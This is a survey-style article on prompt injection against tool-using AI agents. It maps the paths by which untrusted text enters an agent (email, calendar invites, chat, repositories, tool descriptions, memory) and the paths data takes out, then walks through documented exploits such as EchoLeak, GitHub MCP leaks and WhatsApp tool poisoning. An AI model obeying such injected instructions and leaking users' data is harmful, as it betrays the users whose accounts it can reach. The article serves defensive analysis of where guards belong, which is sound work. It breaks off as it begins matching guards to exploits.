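# Where untrusted text enters tool-using AI agents and where guards belong

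## How text enters and leaves a tool-using agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads some text and proposes an operation, such as searching a mailbox or opening a web page. The program carries out the operation, and the model reads the result before it proposes the next one. The available operations are the agent's tools. A tool call is a request to run a tool with specific arguments, and a tool result is the text it returns. People use such agents to sort mail, book travel, browse the web and write software.

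A tool-using agent often reads text written by people its user has never met. Because a language model takes instructions in ordinary language, anyone who can get text in front of it can try to give it orders. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022. The harm depends partly on how the text reaches the agent and partly on what the agent can do afterwards. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from older security work for these conditions. A "source" is a way to influence the system, a "sink" is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, and an attacker needs both.

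### The loop, one step at a time

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, give the loop a compact notation. LivePI is a set of injection tests on OpenClaw, an agent with live access to mail, chat, files and a cryptocurrency wallet, but the notation fits tool-using agents in general. At step t the model works from a context, which has four parts:

Cₜ = (C_sys-dev, C_user, C_agent,t, C_env,t)

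C_sys-dev contains the system and developer rules. C_user is the authorised user's request. C_agent,t contains the agent's own messages and proposed actions so far, and C_env,t contains everything received from the outside world so far: tool results, documents, mail, web pages, repository files and group-chat messages. The last two parts grow as the work goes on, so they carry the index t.

A prompt-construction map Γ turns the context Cₜ into the sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model receives, xₜ = Γ(Cₜ). The model policy Π, which is the model together with its rule for choosing an output, turns that sequence into a proposal, uₜ = Π(xₜ). The proposal is either a reply in ordinary language or a tool call (i, a), which means tool number i with arguments a. For a tool call, an execution gate P takes the context and the proposal and returns "allow", "review" or "block".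 If the gate allows the call, the tool runs and returns an observation oₜ. Under "review" the program waits for a person to approve, and under "block" nothing runs. The program then adds the proposal and any observation to the context, and step t+1 begins.

The model has already read the untrusted text and used it to plan before the gate has a tool call to examine. The gate also checks only tool calls, so replies go out without passing through it, even though they can leak data too, depending on how the application displays them.

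### Message roles and the single stream

Programs label each message in the context with a role that identifies its source. OpenAI's (2025) format guide for the open-weight gpt-oss models lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. When instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in that order, with tool results last. If models always followed this ranking, an instruction inside a web page fetched by a tool could not override the user's request.

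The problem is that the model receives the labels in the same stream as the text. The guide shows a complete exchange about the weather as the model receives it. The settings, developer's instructions, tool descriptions, user's question, model's reasoning, tool call and weather service's answer are all in one sequence, separated by special marker tokens. A model has to learn from training to give the markers more weight than the words around them.

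In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A database can take a query and its parameters separately, and will then never run a parameter as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can persuade it to use its privileges, and thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fix the underlying problem.

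Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much weight role labels carry inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probe on an ordinary conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% on the probe's scale for "reasoning" with its proper label, 83% with every label removed, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, so the score came almost entirely from the text's style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the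 most.

Labels and training still have some value. In the same paper, ordinary injections in a web page succeeded 0–2% of the time against all but one of the models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models having memorised familiar attacks rather than being able to tell who is speaking. If they are right, low success rates for known attacks do not reliably predict how often new ones will succeed.

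Whoever builds the agent also decides which label a text gets, and can choose badly. Zhao and colleagues read OpenClaw's code and found that it labels mail and web pages as tool results but adds group-chat messages under the role "user". A stranger in the group therefore gets the same label as the agent's owner, and attacks by that path worked on all five models they tried. An early version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2024) document on how its models should behave, had already described the user role as a place for end users' input and a catch-all for data. Tool descriptions can rank even higher than user messages. The gpt-oss format puts function tool descriptions in the developer message, which ranks above the user's, so a description written by an outside company outranks the user's request.

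### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent types instructions meant to override the developer's rules. Early work on prompt injection assumed this kind of attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a third party leaves instructions in content that the agent will read as part of its work. They recognized that once an application fetches documents or pages for itself, an attacker needs no access to the application and only has to write something it is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. With indirect injection, the main victim also shifts from the developer to the user, whose mail and accounts the agent can access.

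Sources use these terms differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for instructions from third parties, which would exclude direct injection. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as when a user pastes text from a web page without noticing that it contains instructions. Greshake and colleagues treat this as indirect injection because a stranger wrote the text. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, classify instructions that an attacker slips into a harmless user's input as direct injection because they arrive through that input. The channel probably matters more than the author when deciding where a guard belongs, but the user here is still a victim, not an attacker.

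### The paths in, and who can write to them

In a survey of 128 papers, Kim and colleagues sort attackers by their access: outsiders who can only change things the agent may fetch, people who can supply part of its input, and insiders who can reach its components. The following map shows which of these attackers have access to each path.

| Path in | How the text reaches the context | Who can write to it |
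|---|---|---|
| User turn | The user types or pastes it | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes |
| Shared chat | A member of the group mentions the agent | Any member of the group |
| Email | A mail tool returns the message | Anyone who has the address |
| Retrieved document | A file or search tool returns it | Anyone who can edit the file or get one into the folder |
| Web page | A browser or search tool returns it | The site's owner, and visitors if the site takes comments or posts |
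| Repository file | The agent reads, installs or imports it | The owner and contributors; for packages, anyone who publishes one |
| Tool description | The program loads it before any call | The tool's provider |
| Memory | The program restores notes from earlier sessions | The agent, and so anyone whose text the agent has read |
| Another agent's message | It arrives as a request or a result | The other agent, and so anyone whose text that agent has read |

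Email is one of the most open paths because anyone can send it without permission. An attacker must first gain access to a shared folder or a private group chat to use it. However, Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw with its default group setting, which let any participant address the agent, even without having paired an account with it.

Tool descriptions are an easily overlooked way for untrusted text to enter an agent. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting a model to outside servers that offer tools. The agent's program loads the descriptions at the start, so a malicious one can influence the model before anyone calls the tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) concludes that asking the user to approve each call does not help against text that has already had its effect. The protocol's specification (2025) tells developers to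 treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Reading a description carefully at installation may not be enough, because the provider can change it later. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, noted that some programs show the user a description once and give no notice of later changes.

Sources differ on who can poison an agent's memory. Kim and colleagues list memory poisoning under the insider, who can alter the store directly, and consider that threat less practical. But Greshake and colleagues had already described an outsider's route, in which the agent reads an injected text and copies it into its own memory, where it persists into later sessions. Anyone who can send the agent an email may therefore be able to write to its memory without insider access. Similarly, in a team of agents, a message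 from another agent is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy text that agent has read.

Some harmful inputs contain no instructions to the agent. A package from a public repository can contain code that runs when the agent installs or imports it, and a false account number in an invoice can misdirect a payment. A filter that looks for commands in text will miss both.

### The paths out

An agent has fewer routes for causing harm than for taking in untrusted text. Most of the routes for harm go through the arguments of a tool call, such as the recipient and body of an email, the account and amount of a payment, or the contents of a file.

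Network requests can leak data even when an agent uses them only to read. A request for a web page gives the site's owner the full address, which can contain anything the agent has read. Kim and colleagues divide tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. Guarding only the execution tools would miss this kind of leak. OpenAI built a check for its own products, Safe Url, that detects when a link would pass information from the conversation to a third party. The system then either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

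Code execution is the broadest output path because a script can do anything its account has permission to do, in steps that don't pass back through the model or the gate. Any damage from a memory write comes later, when the stored text returns to the agent's context.

Text also leaves the agent in its reply. If an application displays only plain text, the reply can mislead its reader but cannot send data anywhere. But many applications turn parts of the reply into links or load images from addresses in it. A link sends a request only when someone clicks it, while the application requests an image as soon as the reply appears on screen. That request carries the image's address, including any data in the address.

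### Three positions for a guard

An input-side guard checks or filters text, including tool results, before the model reads it. An action-side guard checks a proposed tool call and its arguments before the call runs. An output-side guard checks the agent's reply, including any links and images the application would load when displaying it. In LivePI's notation, the input-side guard works on the observation oₜ before it enters the next prompt, and the action-side guard is the gate P. The notation has no symbol for an output-side guard.

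Zhao and colleagues built a defence with two of the three. Their input-side layer flags incoming text that matches known injection patterns. Their action-side layer applies fixed rules to the tool's name, its arguments, what the call would do, the flags from the first layer and the state of the session. They argue for keeping both, because the action-side layer acts only after the model has taken in the text. David C leans towards putting more of the effort into fixed limits on what the system can do, arguing that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

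In a guard's name, "input" and "output" can refer to either the agent or the tool, so a reader who compares results by name alone can credit them to the wrong position. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests a "Tool-Input Firewall" that strips needless private data from a call's arguments before the tool runs. Those arguments are input to the tool, but they are leaving the agent, so this is an action-side guard. The paper's "Tool-Output Firewall" cleans tool results before the agent reads them, which makes it an input-side guard. The paper also describes an earlier system that uses "input firewall" in the reverse sense, for a guard that cleans data on its way to the agent.

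### An example: the login code in the mailbox

Suppose an agent has one tool that fetches unread mail and another that sends mail. Its user asks for a summary of the unread messages. There are three: a colleague has moved a meeting, an online service has sent a one-time login code, and a stranger has asked the agent to forward that code to an outside address.

| Step | What joins the context | Who wrote it | What the model may propose | Where a guard would sit |
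|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules, two tool descriptions, the request for a summary | Developer, tool provider, user | A call that fetches unread mail | Action-side, before the fetch runs |
| 2 | The call and its result, all three messages | Agent, colleague, online service, stranger | A summary, or a call that sends the code | Input-side, before the messages join; action-side, before the send runs |
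| 3 | The send call and a confirmation, if the call ran | Agent, mail tool | A summary for the user | Output-side, before the user sees the reply |

Nothing is wrong at step 1, and a guard on the fetch call should allow it. The danger begins at step 2, when the agent has a secret, a stranger's request and a tool that can send mail all at the same time.

The input-side guard has to judge the stranger's message on its own, which isn't easy because many legitimate emails ask the recipient to forward something. The action-side guard has more evidence. The user asked only for a summary, but the call would email a login code to an address the user never mentioned. This advantage shrinks when the task itself involves sending mail. In LivePI's email tests, the user asks the agent to check the five latest messages and reply, so a send call is expected, and only its recipient and contents can reveal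 the attack.

An output-side guard checks the summary at step 3, which is too late to stop the email containing the code, and the summary may show nothing wrong. But if the model instead puts the code into the address of an image in its summary, the code leaves when the application displays the reply. There is no send call for the action-side guard to examine, so only the output-side guard can still stop the leak.

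### How to score an attack and a guard

Researchers mostly report three numbers, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the definitions they usually start from. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing on the attacker's behalf.

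All three are necessary. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A weak model can also look safer than it is. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even after falling for the injection.

Papers define utility under attack and attack success differently. Suppose the agent forwards the login code and then writes a perfect summary. That run does not count toward utility under attack as AgentDojo defines it. It does count under the looser definition used by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, which is the share of user tasks solved while injected content is present. They report 50% utility under attack and 58% attack success for GPT-4o with no guard. These add up to more than 100%, so some runs must have counted toward both. Zhao and colleagues define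 attack success more strictly, requiring both that the injected text influenced the agent's course and that the malicious goal was achieved.

Most tests of guards use the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates four workplaces with 74 tools in total. It pairs every user task in a workplace with every attacker goal in that workplace.

| Suite | Subject | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
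| Workspace | Mail, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments and statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |

That makes 629 cases. Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949 in the version they used. Eight more attacker goals in Workspace would account for exactly the 320 extra cases. If that is the reason for the difference, Workspace, which covers mail, calendar and files, now makes up well over half of any pooled score. One of the original Workspace goals is to send a security code to an outside address, much as in the mailbox example.

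The benchmark puts the attacker's text where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email or in a file. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that researchers can also give the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request, as a control to test whether it can carry out the goal. After each run, short programs inspect the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine the result. Debenedetti and colleagues chose programs over a second language model because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

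AgentDojo is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four of its suites, and *StepGuard* (2026) used AgentDojo to test an action-side guard. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report flawed success measures, programming errors and weak attacks in popular benchmarks, including AgentDojo. It also covers fewer paths than the map, because its standard attacks arrive in tool results and leave out group chats under the user role, poisoned tool descriptions and memory. The attacker goals its designers give as examples (send a code, pass on a phishing link, book the most expensive hotel, empty an account) all go through a tool call, so a good score is little evidence of protection against data leaving through an image in the reply.

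## Documented exploits, sorted by the path the instructions took in

Security researchers have attacked real products through most of the paths on the map. They typically plant text in accounts they own, record what the agent does after reading it, and tell the vendor before they publish. Some flaws then get a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reports of attackers harming people outside such tests are much rarer. Each case below is a demonstration unless it mentions victims.

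### Email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail, files and chats. For each question, it retrieves items that look relevant, which can include emails from outside the organisation. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, a security company's research group, used one such email to extract private data from Copilot. The sender needed only an employee's email address.

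Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, including the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. But it could not send mail on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, so the data had to leave in the reply. Copilot put private data into the address of an image in its reply, and the employee's browser requested the image as soon as the reply appeared. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the attacker's email or follow a link, though the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email.

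Microsoft had guards on both the model's input and its output. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from replies, and a browser policy limited the sites from which the page could load images. The attack got past all three, and the image request went through a Microsoft Teams service that the browser policy allowed.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April, deployed the full fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, in June. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), and customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft now strips some links and embedded images from outside content. Its patches also reportedly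 let organisations restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. EchoLeak targeted a real product but had no known victims, and whether it was the first is debatable. Willison described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 cases, including an August 2024 email attack on the same product that extracted login codes, much as in the mailbox example. Ravia makes a narrower claim, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious item or could extract only limited kinds of data.

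Willison also uses EchoLeak to illustrate the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The trifecta adds private data to the source and sink that OpenAI lists. Its three conditions are a useful check on the other leaks, because the leaks differ mostly in who supplied the text and how the data left.

### Calendar invitations

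Anyone who has a person's email address can send them a calendar invitation, and an assistant can read its text later, when the person asks about upcoming events. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used invitations, emails and shared documents to attack three versions of Google's Gemini assistant: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. Gemini's central model plans each task and passes parts of it to helper agents for mail, calendar, files and home devices, so text from a calendar invitation could also affect mail, files and home devices.

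The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks. Some stayed within Google's services, for example by deleting the user's calendar events or extracting emails. Others opened the windows and switched on the boiler in the user's apartment. Gemini could also start other apps on the phone, so the researchers made it stream video of the user through Zoom and reveal the user's location through a web browser. In those attacks the data left through an app outside the assistant. The researchers ran every test on their own accounts.

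Google has described five layers of protection for Gemini: classifiers for injected text, added safety reminders for the model, removal of suspicious links, user confirmations and user notices. Nassi and colleagues report that these were either ineffective or not yet in place when they did the study. They don't say which was true of each layer, so the case is poor evidence about any single one.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google had deployed more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that detect injected text. In its statement, Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the attacks had run on its live products. It may have meant only that nobody had used them against the public.

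In January 2026, Miggo Security published another calendar attack on Gemini. The victim again only had to ask about upcoming events. Gemini then wrote details of private meetings into a new calendar event and added the attacker to it, according to TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*. Google has since patched the flaw, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026).

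Nassi and colleagues had reported the calendar to Google as a path for injections almost a year before TechRadar presented it as new. The new part was how data got out, through a calendar event that the attacker could open like any other guest. Google's earlier repairs probably did not cover this route, since Miggo published its findings seven months after Google announced them.

### Chat channels

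An early attack through workplace chat targeted Slack AI, which answers questions about a workspace's messages. In August 2024 researchers showed that a message in a public channel, open to everyone in the workspace, could make Slack AI leak the contents of private channels. Brodt and colleagues group this attack with others in which the planted text stays in a store of documents or messages until a question makes the assistant retrieve it. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know when the victim will ask.

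Attackers can also use chat to get data out. Anthropic once published a tool server that let agents read and post Slack messages. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a demonstration in which a user of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, asks about a document that contains an attacker's instructions. The agent then posts a link in a private Slack channel. The attacker cannot read the channel, but Slack fetches a preview of the link, and that request carries any data in the link's address to an outside server. Anthropic no longer maintains the tool server.

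With both the preview and the image in EchoLeak, a convenience feature makes the network request without anyone clicking. With the preview, though, the data first passes through the tool call that posts the message.

### Issues and pull requests

GitHub is a website where developers keep code in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone with an account can report a problem with a public repository by opening an issue. A developer proposes a change to the code by opening a pull request, which is public if the repository is.

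Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports a test with an account that owned one public repository and several private ones. The user had connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official tool server and asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. One issue contained an attacker's instructions. The agent read the private repositories, then opened a pull request in the public one that listed the user's private projects, planned move to South America and salary.

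The agent had permission for every step because its GitHub connection covered both kinds of repository. Two guards could in principle have stopped the attack. The model's training was one, and it failed. The other was the application, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users permanently allow calls and then stop watching them.

Invariant Labs does not consider this a flaw in the server's code and thinks GitHub cannot fix it alone, since the server did what an authorised user's agent asked. The case has no CVE number. The developer akhilesharora, on the project page *Exfil through an approved tool*, reports finding no vendor response and says a later report that reproduced the problem got no official reply.

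GitHub (2025) warns that public issues and comments can trick agents into pasting credentials into tool calls. Since August 2025, its server has scanned calls that involve public repositories for such secrets. The scan would be unlikely to recognise the salary and moving plan that leaked in the demonstration, because neither is a credential.

A similar attack appeared in July 2026 on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing, reviewing and releasing code. Francisco Rosales, a researcher at Manifold Security, hid instructions in a pull request's description, in a form that the website doesn't display but the tool server returns in full. When a developer asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent approved it, started a release, opened an internal page of production secrets and posted the contents as a comment.

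Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that anyone who can open a pull request could plant such text, but the agent acts on it with the developer's permissions. Microsoft has acknowledged the finding. The main difference from the GitHub case is that a reviewer using the Azure DevOps website would have seen nothing unusual in the description, while a careful person could have noticed the instructions in the GitHub issue.

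A GitHub issue can also do harm without leaking anything. In August 2025, Trail of Bits showed that an issue could lead GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, to insert a backdoor into a software project. Brodt and colleagues note that the altered code could pass human review. The path out is the code itself, which causes harm only after someone accepts and runs it.

### Skills and repository files

Some files exist to give an agent instructions. A skill, for example, is a package of guidance that a user installs so the agent can do a particular kind of task. An injected instruction is harder to spot in such a file than in an email, because the agent is supposed to follow the rest of the file.

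*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used a legitimate skill about secure programming from a collection that OpenAI maintains. The attacker distributed a copy of the skill with added text that people could not see. Once a user had installed the copy and invoked it in Claude, the agent ran a command the attacker had chosen, so the path out was the command line.

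Chang and colleagues classify the skill as a trusted source because the user had accepted it as a resource for the agent, so a rule that restricts only untrusted text would not have applied. The only real guard was the user's inspection of the file before installing it, and the added text did not show up in an ordinary reading. Brodt and colleagues list a related case from January 2026 that used a skill file to extract documents from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work.

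Ordinary repository files can have similar effects. In August 2025, researchers showed that code, an issue or a web page could lead GitHub Copilot to run commands on the developer's machine, a flaw now listed as CVE-2025-53773. AgentHopper, a demonstration from December 2025, spread from one repository to another through the coding assistants that read them. Coding assistants account for seven of the 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026 on the list. Brodt and colleagues attribute this to their being attractive targets, since they can run code and have access to credentials.

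### Tool descriptions

In spring 2025, Invariant Labs drew attention to attacks through tool descriptions, which it named tool poisoning attacks. The company built a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read private keys from the user's computer and pass them in one of its arguments.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack that needed no call to the malicious tool. The agent was connected to two tool servers. A trustworthy server gave it access to the user's WhatsApp messages, and the attacker's server offered a random fact of the day. The attacker's server first presented a harmless tool description, which the user approved, and replaced it the next time the server started. The new description changed how the agent used WhatsApp, and the user's next message went to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached.

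WhatsApp's encryption between phones did not protect the messages because the agent could read them as its user does. The user approved the tool when installing it, but its description was harmless then. The application also asked the user for confirmation before sending the message, but the dialog showed a telephone number that few people would recognise, and the leaked history was not in plain view. Invariant Labs reports no vendor fix and no CVE number.

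Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version without a malicious server. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message, and the agent read it when listing recent chats and leaked the victim's contacts. Invariant Labs found this version slightly harder and had to adapt the text. That difficulty suggests that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, which would fit the ranking in OpenAI's message format. But this is one team's experience with one application, and the two versions also tried to extract different data.

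In 2026 Microsoft warned about the same kind of silent change. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* recounts Microsoft's example, in which a finance agent uses an outside service to add information to invoices. The service keeps its name and summary, but its altered description makes the agent include data on unpaid invoices in an otherwise normal call. Microsoft offers this as an illustration and does not report an actual case.

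### Web pages

Web pages are the oldest of these paths. The attacks on Bing's chat in 2023 used them, and they remain a common way into agents that browse as part of another job. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Devin, Cognition's coding agent, in which the agent visits two of the attacker's pages while researching a task or investigating a GitHub issue. Each page contains part of the attack, and together they lead Devin to make the files on its machine available at a public address and send that address to the attacker.

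When the instructions are split across two pages, a filter that examines each page separately may find nothing alarming in either. Devin's permissions also mattered, because the agent could both start a server and open it to the internet. Brodt and colleagues list another case from August 2025, in which a website led Devin to run malware. In demonstrations from 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's computer-use agent, which operates a whole desktop, also ran malware after visiting a web page.

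One of the browser attacks reported in July 2026 comes through another browser extension, though it resembles web-page injection. Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that any other extension the user has installed can start one of Claude's nine built-in tasks as though the user had clicked on it. Claude can then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

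Anthropic had written the instructions in this case, and the attacker forged only the user's request to run them. Even a perfect filter for injected text would therefore find nothing. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity by default, and as critical when the user has let Claude act without asking, since the confirmation step is then missing too.

### Stored memory

In one demonstration of a memory attack, a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarize a document that seemed to be about Albert Einstein. Copilot provided the summary and, after the user's next reply, saved the attacker's instruction to its memory. In later conversations, that instruction affected answers containing the user's secrets. Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Microsoft Security Response Center, include the case to show why limits on untrusted text may not be enough, since an agent can later treat a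 saved instruction as trusted guidance.

Researchers had shown similar attacks on ChatGPT in 2024. In one from September, a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak the user's later conversations. An October version used the memory to make ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from GitHub issues. Brodt and colleagues compare this to the remote control of ordinary malware, because the attacker could change the instructions without reaching the victim again.

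To undo a memory attack, someone has to find and delete the saved text as well as remove the original page or document. A user who saw only a correct summary has no particular reason to look for the saved text.

### A case with money

In November 2024 someone persuaded Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. Brodt and colleagues describe this as the first real-world financial impact of this kind of attack, and it is the only case they name in which an agent paid out money.

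Freysa shows that a model with authority over money can be persuaded to give it away. It is weak evidence about indirect injection, because the attacker typed messages to the agent, which is direct injection. The money was also the prize in a public game in which people paid to try to talk the agent into releasing it.

The list of 36 cases ends in January 2026, so it cannot cover criminal use later that year. There is little evidence that the indirect attacks described above caused harm. Microsoft found no malicious use of EchoLeak, and Nassi's team and Invariant Labs used their own accounts and data.

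### Cases by path in and path out

Brodt and colleagues record how the attacker's text entered the system in each of the 36 cases. The following count groups their entries by path.

| Path in | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 8 | Bing's chat, ChatGPT's memory |
| Repository content, issue or work ticket | 6 | GitHub Copilot, Cursor |
| Text the attacker typed to the model | 4 | Freysa |
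| Email | 3 | EchoLeak |
| File the user uploaded or installed | 2 | Notion AI, Claude Cowork |
| Text inside a web address | 2 | Microsoft Copilot |
| Chat message | 1 | Slack AI |
| Calendar invitation | 1 | Gemini |
| Tool server | 1 | Agents using MCP tools |
| Web form | 1 | Salesforce Agentforce |
| Image | 1 | GPT-4V |
| Several paths, or not specified | 6 | Google Gemini Enterprise |

The ranking does not depend much on the mixed cases. If each is counted under every path listed for it, web pages rise to ten, repositories and tickets to eight, and email to six. Memory has no separate row because the list records how the text first arrived.

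Data theft is the most common result, occurring in 20 of the 36 cases. In five others, the attacker's code runs on the machine. In three, the model only gives a false or forbidden answer. The results of the other eight range from self-spreading text to control of home devices.

The list gives the result of each attack but usually not how the data left. The 11 indirect attacks described above in enough detail to identify that route are a better basis for studying it. This count excludes the Claude for Chrome case, in which the attacker wrote no text.

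| Path out | Cases | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a place the attacker can read | 3 | Gemini calendar event, GitHub pull request, Azure DevOps comment |
| Sending or posting a chat message | 3 | Both WhatsApp attacks, Anthropic's Slack server |
| Running commands or opening the machine to the internet | 2 | Claude skill, Devin |
| The reply to the user | 2 | EchoLeak, Copilot's memory |
| Home devices and other apps | 1 | Gemini invitations |

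Nine of the 11 leaks happened through tool calls, mostly ordinary ones such as creating an event, posting a comment or sending a message. An agent can therefore leak a lot of data even without tools for running code or making payments.

In four of the attacks, the instructions came in and the data went out through the same service, which was Google Calendar, GitHub, Azure DevOps or WhatsApp. This helps the attacker, who already has an account there and can read what the agent writes. It also makes the final action look normal, since a developer who asks an agent to deal with an issue may well expect a pull request. EchoLeak needed a more elaborate way to get the data out, probably because Copilot had no tool for sending messages to outsiders.

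### How cases get into the record

Neither table measures how often attackers use each path. Researchers choose which products to test, and a new path or a famous product attracts more attention than another variation on an email attack. Chang and colleagues say they chose their six cases to differ from one another. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, though their list omits Invariant Labs' GitHub attack of May 2025. Nassi co-authored both that list and the Gemini study it includes.

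Commercial interests also affect what gets published. Aim Labs and Invariant Labs both recommend their own companies' guards in the reports that announce the attacks, and a company that sells protection has little reason to publish failed attempts. The attacks are still real, and Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak by fixing it.

Brodt and colleagues list 3 cases from 2023, 12 from 2024, and 21 from 2025 and January 2026. They also find that attacks have involved more stages over time. The list isn't enough to tell whether these trends reflect more dangerous attacks, because there were also more agents to attack, with more tools, and more people looking for flaws in them.

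The record also depends on what vendors choose to disclose. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers would not have noticed if Microsoft and Aim Labs had kept quiet. Counting CVE numbers misses some attacks, because the numbers suit defects in a particular piece of software. The GitHub attack has no CVE number because its discoverers attributed the problem to the combination of model, permissions and public text.

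The largest gap is that case reports describe a few successes but not the number of attempts. Ten published web-page attacks could come from twenty attempts or from twenty thousand. A path with few cases may be well defended, or researchers may have neglected it.

Risk scores do not fill this gap. Nassi and colleagues estimate the likelihood of each threat by rating six factors from 0 to 3 and taking the average:

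L = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

The likelihood score averages ratings for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and the user's involvement, with higher ratings for easier attacks. Suppose someone with little expertise can prepare an attack on a laptop in less than a day and use it at any time. The attacker needs only the victim's address, and the victim only has to ask an everyday question. The attack scores (3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6, or about 2.67, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". The score doesn't depend on whether anyone has tried the attack. The researchers combine likelihood with impact, so their rating of 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical is a judgement about how easy and harmful the attacks are.

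Real attacks may also go unrecorded because the victims cannot work out what happened. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that produced a false report. The agent's log was enough to rule out an invented answer and manipulated web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in its knowledge base. But the log didn't show which operation had added the document. The agent's source code contained 1,895 calls through which outside text might have entered, and the log ruled out only 377 of them.

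Cai and colleagues built a tool that traces such incidents through the source code, and it found the correct entry point in all eight attacks they tried, across five applications. The tool works for programs in which ordinary code sets the order of steps. They leave agents such as OpenClaw, where the model chooses each step as it goes, to future research.

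## Which guard could have stopped each documented exploit

A guard can stop an action only if it has the information needed to detect what is wrong with that action. In the mailbox example, the action-side guard could compare the send call with the user's request for a summary, but the input-side guard could not. The same test applies to the published attacks.

We assume that an input-side guard receives one incoming item at a time, along with its source; an action-side guard receives the proposed call, its arguments, the user's request and the earlier calls; and an output-side guard receives the user's request and the reply, including its links and images. Many real guards receive less information.

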